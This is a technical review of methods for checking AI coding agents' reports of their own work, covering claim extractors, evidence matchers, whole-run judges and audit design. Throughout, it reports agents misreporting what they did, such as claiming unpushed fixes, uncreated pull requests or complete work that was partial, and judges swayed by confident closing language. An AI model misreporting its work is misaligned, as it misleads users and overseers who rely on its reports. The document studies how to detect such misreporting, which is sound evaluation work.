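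Yang and colleagues describe a report in which lost context would have the same effect. An agent pushed a fix to a branch and told the user that it was ["already on that PR"](), but the pull request under discussion had merged over an hour before the fix existed. If an extractor returned "The fix is on the branch", the records would support it. In context, though, the agent claimed that the merged pull request contained the fix, which the records contradict.

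Web search adds noise, and Metropolitansky and Larson do not report how often two searches for the same claim lead to different verdicts. Some of the 11.5% may come from this noise rather than from lost context. The share of desirable outcomes was almost the same with Bing (80.5%) as with Google (80.6%), so the total is stable, but individual verdicts may not be. An agent's records are fixed, so the same test on agents' reports should be less noisy.

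The four extractors compare as follows, again with Google for the last two columns.

| Extractor | Claims | Entailed | Checkable elements covered | Support only without context | Support only with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 7.1% | 5.9% |

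Nearly everything VeriScore returned was in the text, so a reviewer who checked only the extractors' output would rank it first or tied with Claimify. But it left out 44% of the checkable content. DnD had the best coverage but also invented the most claims. Metropolitansky and Larson also penalise extractors for including uncheckable content. DnD did badly on this measure, leaving out only 19.5% of such elements, against 88.8% for Claimify. In an agent's report, these would be remarks such as "the code is much cleaner now", which a matcher cannot confirm or refute.

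### How well the automatic measures matched people

GPT-4o both extracted the claims and judged them, so the scores depend on how accurately it judged. Metropolitansky and Larson checked each measure by hand on a sample of 80.

To check entailment, they first tried an existing language-inference model but gave it up after it disagreed with their own labels on 32 of the 80 claims in one configuration and 12 in another. GPT-4o disagreed on five. In three of those, it accepted a claim that the text did not entail. One of these claims credited the Curiosity rover to NASA, which is true but was not in the answer. This error is to be expected when a model judges claims it wrote itself, because it has the same background knowledge in both roles.

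Three wrong acceptances are a lot when the reported rate is 99.0%. GPT-4o must have accepted about 77 of the 80 claims, so roughly 4% of its acceptances were wrong, with a margin of error from about 1% to 11%. If those errors were spread evenly across the four extractors, Claimify's true rate would be nearer 95%, but the sample is too small to support a firmer estimate.

For coverage, they found the list of elements sound for 76 of 80 sentences and then reviewed 806 judgements about whether an extractor had covered an element. They disagreed with 25. In 24 of those, GPT-4o had counted a missing element as covered, so the coverage figures are probably a few points too high. In the decontextualization test, 76 of 80 decisions about the missing context were sound.

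Two exclusions probably make coverage look better as well. The test left out sentences that Claimify discarded as ambiguous, although in a report checker these would be dropped claims. This effect is likely small, because discarded and malformed sentences together made up 9% of the total, and malformed ones alone about 8%. The test also kept only the 81% of remaining sentences for which GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on whether there was anything to check. The annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 among themselves on that question.

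All of this evidence comes from fact-checking text. Copilot's answers are encyclopedic prose about the world, while an agent's report is a short account of its own work, full of file names and references to earlier messages. An extractor could do better on reports because their statements are more regular, or worse because so much of their meaning depends on the conversation.

### Newer evaluations

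Claimify processes one sentence at a time, which is easier than extracting claims from a whole document. Makaiová and colleagues consider extraction trivial when the input is a single sentence, often one that researchers wrote for the purpose. Extractors score much lower on whole documents.

Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, asked ten models to find forward-looking claims in 50 complete pre-IPO filings. Three annotators independently marked the claims in each filing, and the 5,066 claims marked by at least two of them formed the reference list. The models' recall ranged from 17.7% to 82.9%, and no model's precision reached 18%. GPT-6 Luna's recall was 72.9%.

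The models answered with sentence numbers from the filing, so they could not invent text. Their precision was low because they selected far more sentences than the annotators did, and some of the extra sentences must be claims that only one annotator had marked. Precision against a reference list therefore measures agreement about what to include. To measure how often an extractor invents claims, a developer needs to check whether the source entails each one.

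Recall also depended on the type of claim. GPT-6 Luna found 80.4% of claims about market opportunity but only 45.2% of claims about organisation and culture, the type on which nine of the ten models had their lowest recall. When Kannan and colleagues gave the models the annotated claims and asked only for a category, accuracy on this type fell much less than recall had. The models could mostly classify these claims correctly but often missed them in a long document.

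The three extractors tested in *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built on peer reviews of scientific papers, also differed mostly in how often they dropped claims. Their precision was similar, at 0.87 to 0.89, but their recall was 0.54, 0.59 and 0.76. The extractor with the highest recall returned 2,464 claims, and the other two returned 739 and 923. A language model scored the extracted claims against the reference claims.

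*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 84.3% for claims extracted from 60 research papers, slightly below two general-purpose coding agents on the same task (84.8% and 85.1%). The annotators built the reference list by removing invalid claims from the system's own output and adding missing ones. They read the full papers, but they probably still missed some dropped claims because they started from the system's list. The system guards well against invention by keeping the source passage for each claim and confirming that the passage appears in the paper.

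Invention seems to be the rarest error in these studies. In *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a hand check of 50 sets of claims from biomedical answers found redundant splitting in 12 sets, merged claims in 8 and invented claims in 3. Those 3 are 6% of the sets, so invented claims make up a smaller share of all claims. The check had no category for dropped claims. The paper treats invented claims as a small problem because the verification stage marks them as unsupported. That reasoning holds for a system that displays warnings, but not for one that uses the results as a reward.

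The closest match to agents' writing is *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports that agents write. *DEER* reports that its checking process reaches about 91% of verifiable claims. The agents' reports describe what they found in their sources, so they are more like Copilot's answers than an account of edits and test runs.

Some extractors drop claims by design. The one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) returns at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer. Most agent reports would fit under that cap, but a long report could lose everything after its tenth claim. The extractor's prompt also instructs the model to copy each claim as written, however implausible, so that the checker does not verify a "silently corrected paraphrase". This instruction matters even more for agent reports, because a model that knows how software projects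 usually work could easily change a false statement into a true one.

### Plan steps extracted from agents' prose

The nearest direct test on agents, by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, concerns plans. Before acting, an agent often writes a passage about what it will do next, such as reading the config and then updating a handler. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, turned each passage into a list of intended steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then read 50 passages alongside the extracted steps. Of the 171 steps, 33 were not in the text, a precision of 0.807. The extractor missed no steps in 41 of the 50 passages.

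The extractor invented steps in two ways. Sometimes the agent had described a fix, and the extractor inferred that it intended to carry it out. Other times the agent described a plan without proposing to follow it, and the extractor listed the plan's steps as the agent's own. In both cases the extractor kept the content roughly intact but treated a description as an intention. Extractors could make similar mistakes with reports. A closing message may tell the user to run a migration or explain what an earlier commit did, and an extractor could return either as something the agent claims to have done. How often this happens in reports is unknown.

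The paper combines the two results into an F1 of 0.814, above a threshold of 0.75 set in advance. That figure averages a share of steps with a share of passages, so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores above. Nine passages had at least one missed step, so recall over steps was at most 138 out of 147, or 94%, and lower if any passage had more than one.

The 50 checked passages also seem to come only from those for which the extractor returned at least one step. Such passages made up 27.4% of the corpus and averaged 3.4 steps. The 50 also averaged 3.4, whereas a sample of all passages would have averaged about 0.9. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich assume that a passage with an empty list stated no plan, which is probably right in most cases. But if the extractor had missed a plan in just 5% of those passages, it would have missed plans in more than 1,000, and this check could not have found any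 of them.

The same model, with a different prompt, extracted the claims from the agents' reports. The paper validates the plan extractor and, separately, the verdicts on a sample of claims, but it never compares the claims with the reports they came from. An invented claim would therefore have reached the matcher as though the agent had made it.

This extractor may have dropped or merged claims, but the evidence is weak. It found 3.8 claims per closing message on average, while Yang and colleagues' annotated reports, from the same collection of sessions, had 5.8 settled claims each, excluding unresolved ones. But the two samples differ. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the last message of nearly every session, including messages that report little, while Yang and colleagues removed messages that were not work reports. Yang and colleagues' annotators may also have split sentences more finely.

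Yang and colleagues also do not score extraction separately for their own detector. When the detector does not flag an unsupported claim, it may have judged the claim wrongly or never extracted it from the report. They propose reviewing the source reports to estimate what the detector misses.

### Scores that move when only the extractor changes

With the same login report and the same records, merging the two claims about edits lowered the score from 0.4 to 0.25, and dropping the claim about the config raised it to 0.5.

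Extractors can differ greatly in how finely they split answers into claims. From the same 396 answers, VeriScore returned 7,475 claims and DnD 29,036, almost four times as many. Metropolitansky and Larson deliberately leave the fineness of splitting out of their evaluation because, they argue, splitting has no natural end. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into a claim for each state and could eventually yield "California exists". Leaving this out is reasonable for a checker that flags individual claims, but a score that counts claims depends on where the splitting stops.

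FActScore is a widely used measure that splits a text into small facts and calculates the share that a trusted source supports, much like the share of supported claims in a report. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that the score is sensitive to the method of splitting, because it counts every unsupported fact against the model that wrote the text, including those introduced by the splitting step.

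Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, kept the verifier fixed and changed only the extractor. Their outcome was different: whether the pipeline correctly classified a whole text as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones. On a set of ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the results were:

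| Extraction method | Claims per answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the whole answer at once) | 1.00 | 65.3% |
| VeriScore | 5.05 | 67.3% |
| Wice | 5.41 | 64.4% |
| FActScore's method | 8.69 | 57.9% |

FActScore's method scored about nine points below VeriScore's and did worse than not splitting. When the model reviewed and revised its own list of claims, accuracy with FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. The verifier had not changed, so the gain came from better claims.

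The ranking changed with a weaker verifier on a set of short statements from Wikipedia, where FActScore's fine splitting gave the best accuracy of the four. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off: small claims are easier for a weak verifier to judge, but each additional claim is another chance for error. A developer who changes the matcher therefore needs to test it with the extractor again.

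They also found that FActScore's method tended to split statements too finely and repeat claims, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a statement with several parts is left unsplit, the pipeline tends to mark it as supported on evidence for only some of them. *MedRAGChecker* calls merged claims harmless because the checker can still verify them if every part is supported. That is true, but the more important case is a merged claim with one false part, which the checker may mark as supported.

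### Which claims in agents' reports are most at risk

An extraction error does the most damage when the lost wording is what made the claim false. The second column of the table below gives shares of the 339 unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues sorted by type. The third column paraphrases examples from their study, except for the negative claim, which comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The last column is hypothetical.

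| Kind of claim | Share of unsupported claims | What the agent reported | What a careless extractor might return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness ("all", "done") | 110 (32.4%) | All changes are in place | The agent updated the form and the backend |
| Conditions | 71 (20.9%) | The function filters out main-branch sessions before displaying results | The agent added a filter for main-branch sessions |
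| Counts | 11 (3.2%) | Pending to-dos went from 6 to 14 | The agent added pending to-dos |
| Negative claims | no separate category | The agent did not modify the config | nothing |

In each of the first three rows, the records support the careless version of the claim, but the original claim was wrong. In the first row, the form and the backend had changed, but other controls on the same page had not. In the second, the filter existed, but under one condition the program never obtained the list it needed. In the third, the agent had added four to-dos, bringing the total to ten.

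The second column is measured, but it covers only false claims that a user noticed and the agent then admitted, so the proportions among all false claims may differ. More than half of the claims in the column depended on a word such as "all", a condition or a number. Extractors may lose exactly this wording, but that is conjecture, since nobody seems to have tested it on agents' reports.

Results from ordinary text make the conjecture plausible for conditions. Hu and colleagues list missing details and missing logical relationships among the errors they found, and in Claimify's evaluation 6.5% of claims passed only because they had lost context. GPT-4o also missed such a loss when judging coverage. One extractor split a sentence about gene therapy into separate claims about its aim and its method, and GPT-4o marked the sentence as covered although none of the claims said that the method served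 the aim. An agent's sentence such as "I tested it with a mock client, so startup should no longer hang" could be split the same way, into a true claim about the test and an unqualified one about startup.

The meaning of "all" and "done" lies outside the report. When the agent that had pushed to the wrong branch wrote "Done", it was making a claim about the pull request the user had named. An extractor can't write that claim from the closing message alone. It also needs the user's request, much as Claimify receives the question with each answer. Giving it the tool calls too would be a mistake, because it could then fit the claims to what happened instead of what the agent reported.

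Counts are probably the least worrying of the four, because a short program can flag any number in the report that is missing from the extracted claims.

There is almost no evidence on how often extractors invent, drop or distort negative claims. Only 5.3% of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were negative, even though the prompt explicitly asked for them. A prompt that asks only what the agent did might well return none. Measuring these errors takes a large sample, because at that rate 50 reports with four claims each would contain about ten negative claims, too few to distinguish an extractor that drops a tenth of them from one that drops a third. The 5.3% is also a share of extracted claims, so negative claims are more common in the reports themselves if the extractor drops them more often than other claims.

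## How often evidence matching gives the wrong verdict

Even with a perfect list of claims, the matcher can fail to find the records that bear on a claim, misread them, or misjudge how much they establish. In the login example, it found the right record (the edit to the login code) and read it correctly, but wrongly treated the edit as proof that the bug was gone.

### Wrong record, misread record, stretched record

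A matcher can pick the wrong record when a log entry resembles what the claim describes. One of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rules pairs a claim that names a file with the first log entry whose target contains that name. If an agent only read session.py but reported editing it, this rule would pair the claim with the read.

Other lookalikes are harder to spot. In a case that Yang and colleagues collected, a user wanted an error message to appear directly on a model-selection card. The agent edited a separate list on the Settings page and reported that the message would show on the card. A matcher looking for an edit that adds the message would find one, but in the wrong part of the interface. Another agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The records contained a healthy result, but it was for an older commit, and later checks found the old process still running.

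Misreading happens when the matcher has the right record but misinterprets it. The linter output that an agent reported as "All clean" is easy to misread because "no fixes applied" sounds like the linter found no problems. In another collected case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but one was a chart button where it had imported the tooltip component and never displayed it. A matcher that saw the import among the changes could easily count the button too.

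In stretching, as in the login mistake, the record is genuine but the claim covers more than the record does. One agent had to make sure new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all got the same indexes. After two tests of the indexes passed, the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the code stopped before creating the indexes whenever a table already had a certain kind of key, a case the tests did not settle. Another agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page still explicitly requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect there.

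Agents overstate their results far more often than they misread or misattribute evidence. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 admitted false claims, of which 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In 45 (13.3%), the agent misreported an action, a number or the result of a check, and in 28 (8.3%) it credited real work to the wrong source, object or version. The other main group was faulty technical explanations (42 claims), and a claim could belong to more than one group. These are agents' mistakes, but a language model used as a matcher reads the same records and may draw the same conclusions, so overstating what the records show is probably its main risk too.

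Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often solutions that genuinely passed an agent's own checks were correct, using ten command-line agents. In each run, language-model judges located the first complete solution and classified the outcome of the agent's checks on it. A replay then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment, where the benchmark's official test determined whether it was correct. The agents' checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of the correct ones. Yet only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct, because most first solutions were wrong (about seven in ten, as the three percentages together imply).

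If such an agent stops there, the records support the claim "my checks found no problem". But a matcher that accepts the same checks as proof that "the solution works" will be wrong about half the time. That figure depends on how hard the tasks are, and a pass would be stronger evidence on easier ones. A matcher still has to compare what a check covered with what the claim covers.

All three failures can also produce false alarms. For example, a matcher may mistake an early failing test run for the final one. It may also require too much evidence, the opposite of stretching, as Yang and colleagues' detector did when it rejected the npm claim because nobody had listed the directory afterwards.

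### The 99-claim check

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model, which they call the adjudicator, for the claims that their rules could not place. It received each claim with the session's candidate actions and returned a verdict. To test it, they drew 99 of these claims, stratified by the adjudicator's verdict, and coded each by hand with that verdict hidden. The coder answered yes or no to whether an action in the log supported the claim.

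| | Adjudicator: supported | Adjudicator: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: supported** | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| **Human: unsupported** | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| **Total** | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The adjudicator and the human agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Chance alone would produce about 45% agreement given how often each called a claim supported, so kappa is only 0.185. In this sample, the adjudicator passed 37 of the 63 claims the human found unsupported, a false-pass rate of 59%, and rejected 7 of the 36 the human found supported, a false-alarm rate of 19%. J is therefore about 0.22. The adjudicator was barely informative, and its errors mostly favoured the agent. The human agreed with only 29 of its 66 "supported" verdicts.

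The confidence interval printed for kappa, 0.109 to 0.262, looks too narrow for 99 claims. It covers about one standard error on either side of the estimate, while the standard formula gives roughly 0.03 to 0.34. Under either interval, kappa is far too low for the adjudicator to be usable.

Neither error rate describes agents' reports in general. Both depend on how many claims of each verdict the stratified sample included, unless the groups are weighted back to their true sizes. The sample also excluded the claims that the rules had settled, which were 45.2% of verdicts. Those claims are presumably easier, but the hand check did not cover them, and the file-name rule above could also make errors.

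The column totals are exactly 66 and 33, as they would be if 33 claims were drawn from each of three verdicts and "partial" was later counted as "supported". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention that the same claims were earlier coded with those three verdicts. If the sample was built this way, some of the 37 false passes may be claims that the adjudicator had called only partly supported.

That earlier coding also raises a doubt about the human labels. Its kappa was even lower, at 0.106, and 77% of the judgements fell in the middle category. The forced choice required the coder to place those claims on one side or the other, and a second coder might have placed some of them differently. Random errors by the coder, however, would have split the disagreements more evenly than 37 to 7. A consistently strict coder could have produced that split, but the judgements in the printed examples do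 not look especially strict.

One agent reported "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local", but its log contains only file reads, three edits and a status command. Another reported "Created PR #117" after eleven calls that inspected an automated build, none of which created a pull request. The coder marked both reports unsupported but accepted "Committed merge resolution" in a session whose log shows the merge, the edits, the commit and the push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not say which of these the adjudicator accepted.

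Checking claims of this kind may not require a language model. A rule could require a push command in the log for any claim about a push and leave only the exceptions, such as a push inside a script, for closer reading. Other unsupported claims contained numbers that nothing in the session could confirm, such as "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests". A rule can flag those too, but it can't determine whether they are false or merely unresolved.

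Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published the failed check beside the plan extractor's passing one and drew no conclusions from the adjudicator's verdicts. Their pipeline marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. They report that share only as a description, and call it a lower bound because the adjudicator was biased towards the agent. Their main results rely on other measures, such as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to, which averaged 90.6%.

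That measure still uses the adjudicator's matches between claims and actions. The paper argues that a lenient adjudicator can only make reports look more complete. This is slightly too strong, because for seven of the 99 claims the human found a supporting action and the adjudicator did not, and such misses make reports look less complete. The effect must be small, though, since a typical report has only four claims to match against 59 actions.

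### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues obtained far better figures from the same public collection of coding sessions. Their detector, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Given the full report and the records that precede it, the detector identifies the claims and returns a verdict on each, with excerpts and reasons. Its instructions are based on the types of false claim the researchers had found, so it checks, for example, whether the evidence belongs to the version named in the report. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

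The test covered 2,356 settled claims from 409 reports. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Yang and colleagues publish.

| | Plain prompt | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, no alarm | 1,794 | 1,830 |
| Supported, alarm (false alarm) | 78 | 42 |
| Unsupported, no alarm (false pass) | 195 | 63 |
| Unsupported, alarm | 289 | 421 |
| Precision of alarms | 78.75% | 90.93% |
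| Recall on unsupported claims | 59.71% | 86.98% |
| Recall on supported claims | 95.83% | 97.76% |
| J | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Yang and colleagues lead with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which is 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the plain prompt. The difference is 12.64 points, with a bootstrap interval of 9.71 to 15.49, so the improvement is well established on this sample. The plain prompt is worse than its macro-F1 suggests, though, since it passed 40% of the unsupported claims.

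One of the claims on which the two methods disagreed said that a list had "infinite scroll". The saved code fetched the next page only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the plain prompt found nothing clearly wrong with the summary.

Yang and colleagues counted a claim as passed if FaithDetector raised no alarm, so the 63 false passes include any unsupported claims that it dropped at extraction. The 13% is therefore the rate for the extractor and matcher together, and the matcher's own rate may be lower. The same rule favors FaithDetector on supported claims, because any that it dropped count as correct passes.

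The table excludes alarms that correspond to no annotated claim. A developer reading the detector's raw output would also see alarms about unresolved claims and about statements the annotators had not listed, so the share of useful alarms could be below 91%.

At a false-alarm rate of 2.2% per claim, a report with six supported claims has about a 13% chance of receiving at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

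FaithDetector's J of 0.85 is also slightly above the 0.80 that a perfect matcher would score in the earlier model, which assumes that annotators agree on 90% of claims and that a fifth of claims are unsupported. This may be because the labels contain fewer errors than the model assumes, since a second author verified them, or because the detector makes some of the same mistakes as the annotators.

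### Why the two studies differ

A J of 0.22 and a J of 0.85 would have very different consequences in training, so the cause of the gap matters. Model strength may be one cause. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for extraction and probably for adjudication too, while GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship. The models also worked from different material. FaithDetector had the full records before the report, whereas their adjudicator received a list of candidate actions. If that list contained the commands without their outputs, the adjudicator could tell that a test command had run but not whether the tests had passed.

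Replacing one general question with FaithDetector's detailed prompt raised J from 0.56 to 0.85, with the same model and records. Part of that gain may come from the detailed prompt supplying the annotators' standard. The plain prompt never defines "unfaithful", which leaves unclear whether an unverified claim counts. Yang and colleagues note that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the list of error types.

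The mix of claims matters at least as much. The adjudicator judged only the claims the rules had left undecided, while FaithDetector judged every settled claim, including simple ones such as which files the agent had edited. Suppose the rules never made a mistake, unsupported claims were equally common in both groups, and the rates from the 99-claim sample held for every claim the adjudicator decided. The whole pipeline would have a false-pass rate of about 32%, a false-alarm rate of about 10% and a J of about 0.58, roughly the level of the plain prompt. These assumptions favor the rules, but the result suggests that claim mix could explain more than half of the gap.

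The reference labels also differ. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether an action in the log supports the claim, so a claim that cannot be settled from the log had to count as unsupported. Yang and colleagues leave such claims out of the test, which excludes many of the plausible but unsupported claims that a lenient matcher is likely to pass.

This probably also explains why estimates of the share of unsupported claims differ. If 35.3% were a lower bound, more than a third of the claims in these sessions would be unsupported, but Yang and colleagues' annotators marked 20.5% of settled claims as unsupported. Part of the difference could also come from claims that the first pipeline's extractor invented, since the log would usually contain no support for them.

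Because both studies use SWE-chat, a researcher could separate these explanations by running both matchers on one set of labelled claims. Until then, 0.85 is best read as what a frontier model with careful instructions can reach on claims that the records can confirm or refute. The 0.22 describes a weaker setup on the remaining, harder claims, under a stricter standard. A developer whose pipeline resembles neither setup can't safely assume that either figure applies to it.

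### Judges that read the whole run

Some developers ask a single model to read the whole run and decide whether the agent succeeded, instead of checking each claim. This judge gives one verdict per run, so it can't identify which sentence of the report was wrong. Like a matcher, it can also mistake the agent's own account for evidence, because that account is part of what it reads.

Advani tested five judge models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which the state of a database determines whether the agent completed the task. The 295 test runs were either true successes, false successes (the agent claimed an outcome that had not happened), or honest failures (the agent said it could not help). Each judge rated whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence level, and these two outputs give every run a suspicion score.

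The measure was AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Judge | Full run | Closing message removed | All agent prose removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
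| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not run |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not run |

Two further prompts, one with a checklist of criteria and one telling the judge to go through the run turn by turn, did no better. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken. All five models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so this limit may not apply to current judges.

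Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident closing language. Three judges rated runs with wording such as "has been successfully processed" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on average, than runs in which the agent admitted failure. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote closing messages that admitted failure as confident announcements of success and left the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 runs (24%).

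However, confident language can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised the AUROC of four of the five judges, but by at most 0.076, and with about 200 runs in the comparison, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. With all of the agent's prose removed, the best judge still reached only 0.605. The judges also seem to have been poor at working out from the tool outputs whether the right change had happened, a matching problem that would remain even if every agent wrote modestly.

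Two other results are weaker than they look because all the runs being judged had failed. Advani also reports that judges gave honest failures higher suspicion scores than false successes, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30, and describes this as anti-correlation with the truth. But a judge that answered every case correctly would give both kinds of run the same score and reach 0.5. The low values do show that judges recognise admitted failures more easily. In a second test, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the best judge reached 0.54. All 200 runs were failures, so a perfect judge would have scored no better.

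The claim that a simple text classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge also needs a correction, because the two were tested on data with very different shares of false successes. When each flagged a tenth of the runs, the judge caught 13% of the false successes and the classifier caught 72%. But nearly half of the runs the judge checked were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. In the classifier's data, only about 7% of runs were false successes, so flagging a tenth could catch them all. The classifier's AUROC on unseen tasks, 0.83, is still well above the judges'.

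The human check in this study tested the reference labels, not the judges. Pattern-matching rules had sorted the failed runs into two groups by the wording of the closing message. A person then classified 200 of them, half from each group, and agreed with the rules on 91.5%. Advani gives a kappa of 0.86. That is slightly higher than the 0.83 implied by 91.5% agreement on two balanced labels, or about 0.84 after allowing for the 11 runs the person called ambiguous. Neither kappa is evidence that an automatic judge agrees with people about whether a task succeeded. In the same exercise, GPT-5 was given the label definitions and agreed with the person on 83.5% of runs, but it was classifying what the agent had written, not judging whether the task had succeeded.

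Judges can do much better if their design makes them look at the evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for agents that operate websites by clicking and typing, where the main records are screenshots. This judge, the Universal Verifier, writes its success criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each, so it is less likely to work from the wrong record. Finally, it scores the criteria with and without the screenshots, and goes with the screenshots where they conflict with the agent's account.

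They compared it with two existing judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, on two sets of runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled 106. Each cell below gives the in-house figure, then the Browserbase figure. Rosset and colleagues call a false pass a false positive.

| Judge and model | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate | J |
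|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.57 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.61 |

A newer model made both older judges stricter, with fewer false passes and more false alarms on both sets. WebVoyager's judge became more informative, but WebJudge became slightly less so. A developer who looked only at the false-pass rate would have counted both upgrades as improvements. The Universal Verifier has by far the fewest false passes, but it rejects about a third of the runs that people accepted.

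The 1% false-pass rate may be too low. The published rates imply that the in-house set contained only about 59 failed runs, so the result is compatible with a true rate of 5%. The same set also seems to have guided the verifier's development over 32 rounds of changes, which tends to make the final score look better than it should. The 8% from the outside annotators is the safer figure. Both figures are for judging whether a web task succeeded, and an agent's individual statements about its work may not be as easy to check.

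Rosset and colleagues also examined how the verifier influenced their labels. The Browserbase annotators judged each run before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and scores. They reversed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier pointed to a problem they had missed. Some of those reversals must be corrections, since a failure may be visible in only one of dozens of screenshots. In other cases the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and there is no way to tell the two apart from this study. The blind labels are therefore the fairer test of the verifier, though they probably contain more human mistakes.

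Whole-run judges are also hard to evaluate on real coding sessions, because serious overselling is rare in any one session and reviewers tend to reread the sessions a judge has flagged. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 sessions and reviewers confirm 180. Its precision is 90%, but if 3% of the unflagged sessions also contain overselling, it has missed 294 cases that reviewers can't find by rereading the flagged sessions. Its false-pass rate is then 62% and its J is 0.38.

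## How to design an audit and correct its estimates

FaithDetector's 13% false-pass rate combines errors from extraction and matching. To improve such a pipeline, a developer needs to know which component to work on and how far to trust a measured error rate.

### Finding the stage that causes an error

An auditor can replace one stage at a time with human work and score the same reports again. With two stages there are four combinations. For the login report they give:

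| Claims listed by | Verdicts given by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 2 of 5 = 0.4 |
| Human | Matcher | 3 of 5 = 0.6 |
| Extractor | Human | 3 of 5 = 0.6 |
| Extractor | Matcher | 4 of 5 = 0.8 |

To fill in the second row, we need the matcher's verdicts on two claims it never received. We assume it flags "All tests pass", because only the auth tests ran, and flags the claim about the config, because it finds the shell command that changed the file. It still passes "The login bug is fixed". Each stage then raises the score by 0.2 on its own, and the two together raise it by 0.4.

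The effects do not always add up this way. A matcher that searched only the calls to the file-editing tool would miss the shell command and pass the config claim, so the second row would read 0.8. Replacing the extractor with a human would then leave the pipeline's score unchanged, because the matcher would wrongly pass the claim that the extractor had dropped. A developer who tried only that substitution would conclude that the extractor was harmless, but the third row shows that it is not. An audit therefore needs all four scores.

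Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. The extractor's 0.2 combines two errors that raised the score and one that lowered it, so an auditor should also keep the list of individual errors. This takes little extra work. Three of the extractor's five claims were already on the human's list, so the third row needs only two new verdicts.

The missing test for FaithDetector is to supply the annotated claims and ask only for verdicts. If the false passes then fell well below 63, extraction would account for the difference.

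### Choosing which claims to label

Unsupported claims are usually the minority, so an auditor who samples claims at random will mostly label supported ones. To find more unsupported ones, auditors often *stratify* by the matcher's verdict, for example by labelling equal numbers of passed and flagged claims. This changes the mix of claims in the sample, which distorts the estimates of both error rates.

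Reweighting removes the distortion. Let *w*S be the number of claims that the matcher marked supported, divided by the number of those that the auditor labelled, and let *w*U be the same ratio for claims marked unsupported. With the counts *a* (correct passes), *b* (false alarms), *c* (false passes) and *d* (correct flags) from the labelled sample:

- false-pass rate = *w*S × *c* / (*w*S × *c* + *w*U × *d*)
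- false-alarm rate = *w*U × *b* / (*w*S × *a* + *w*U × *b*)

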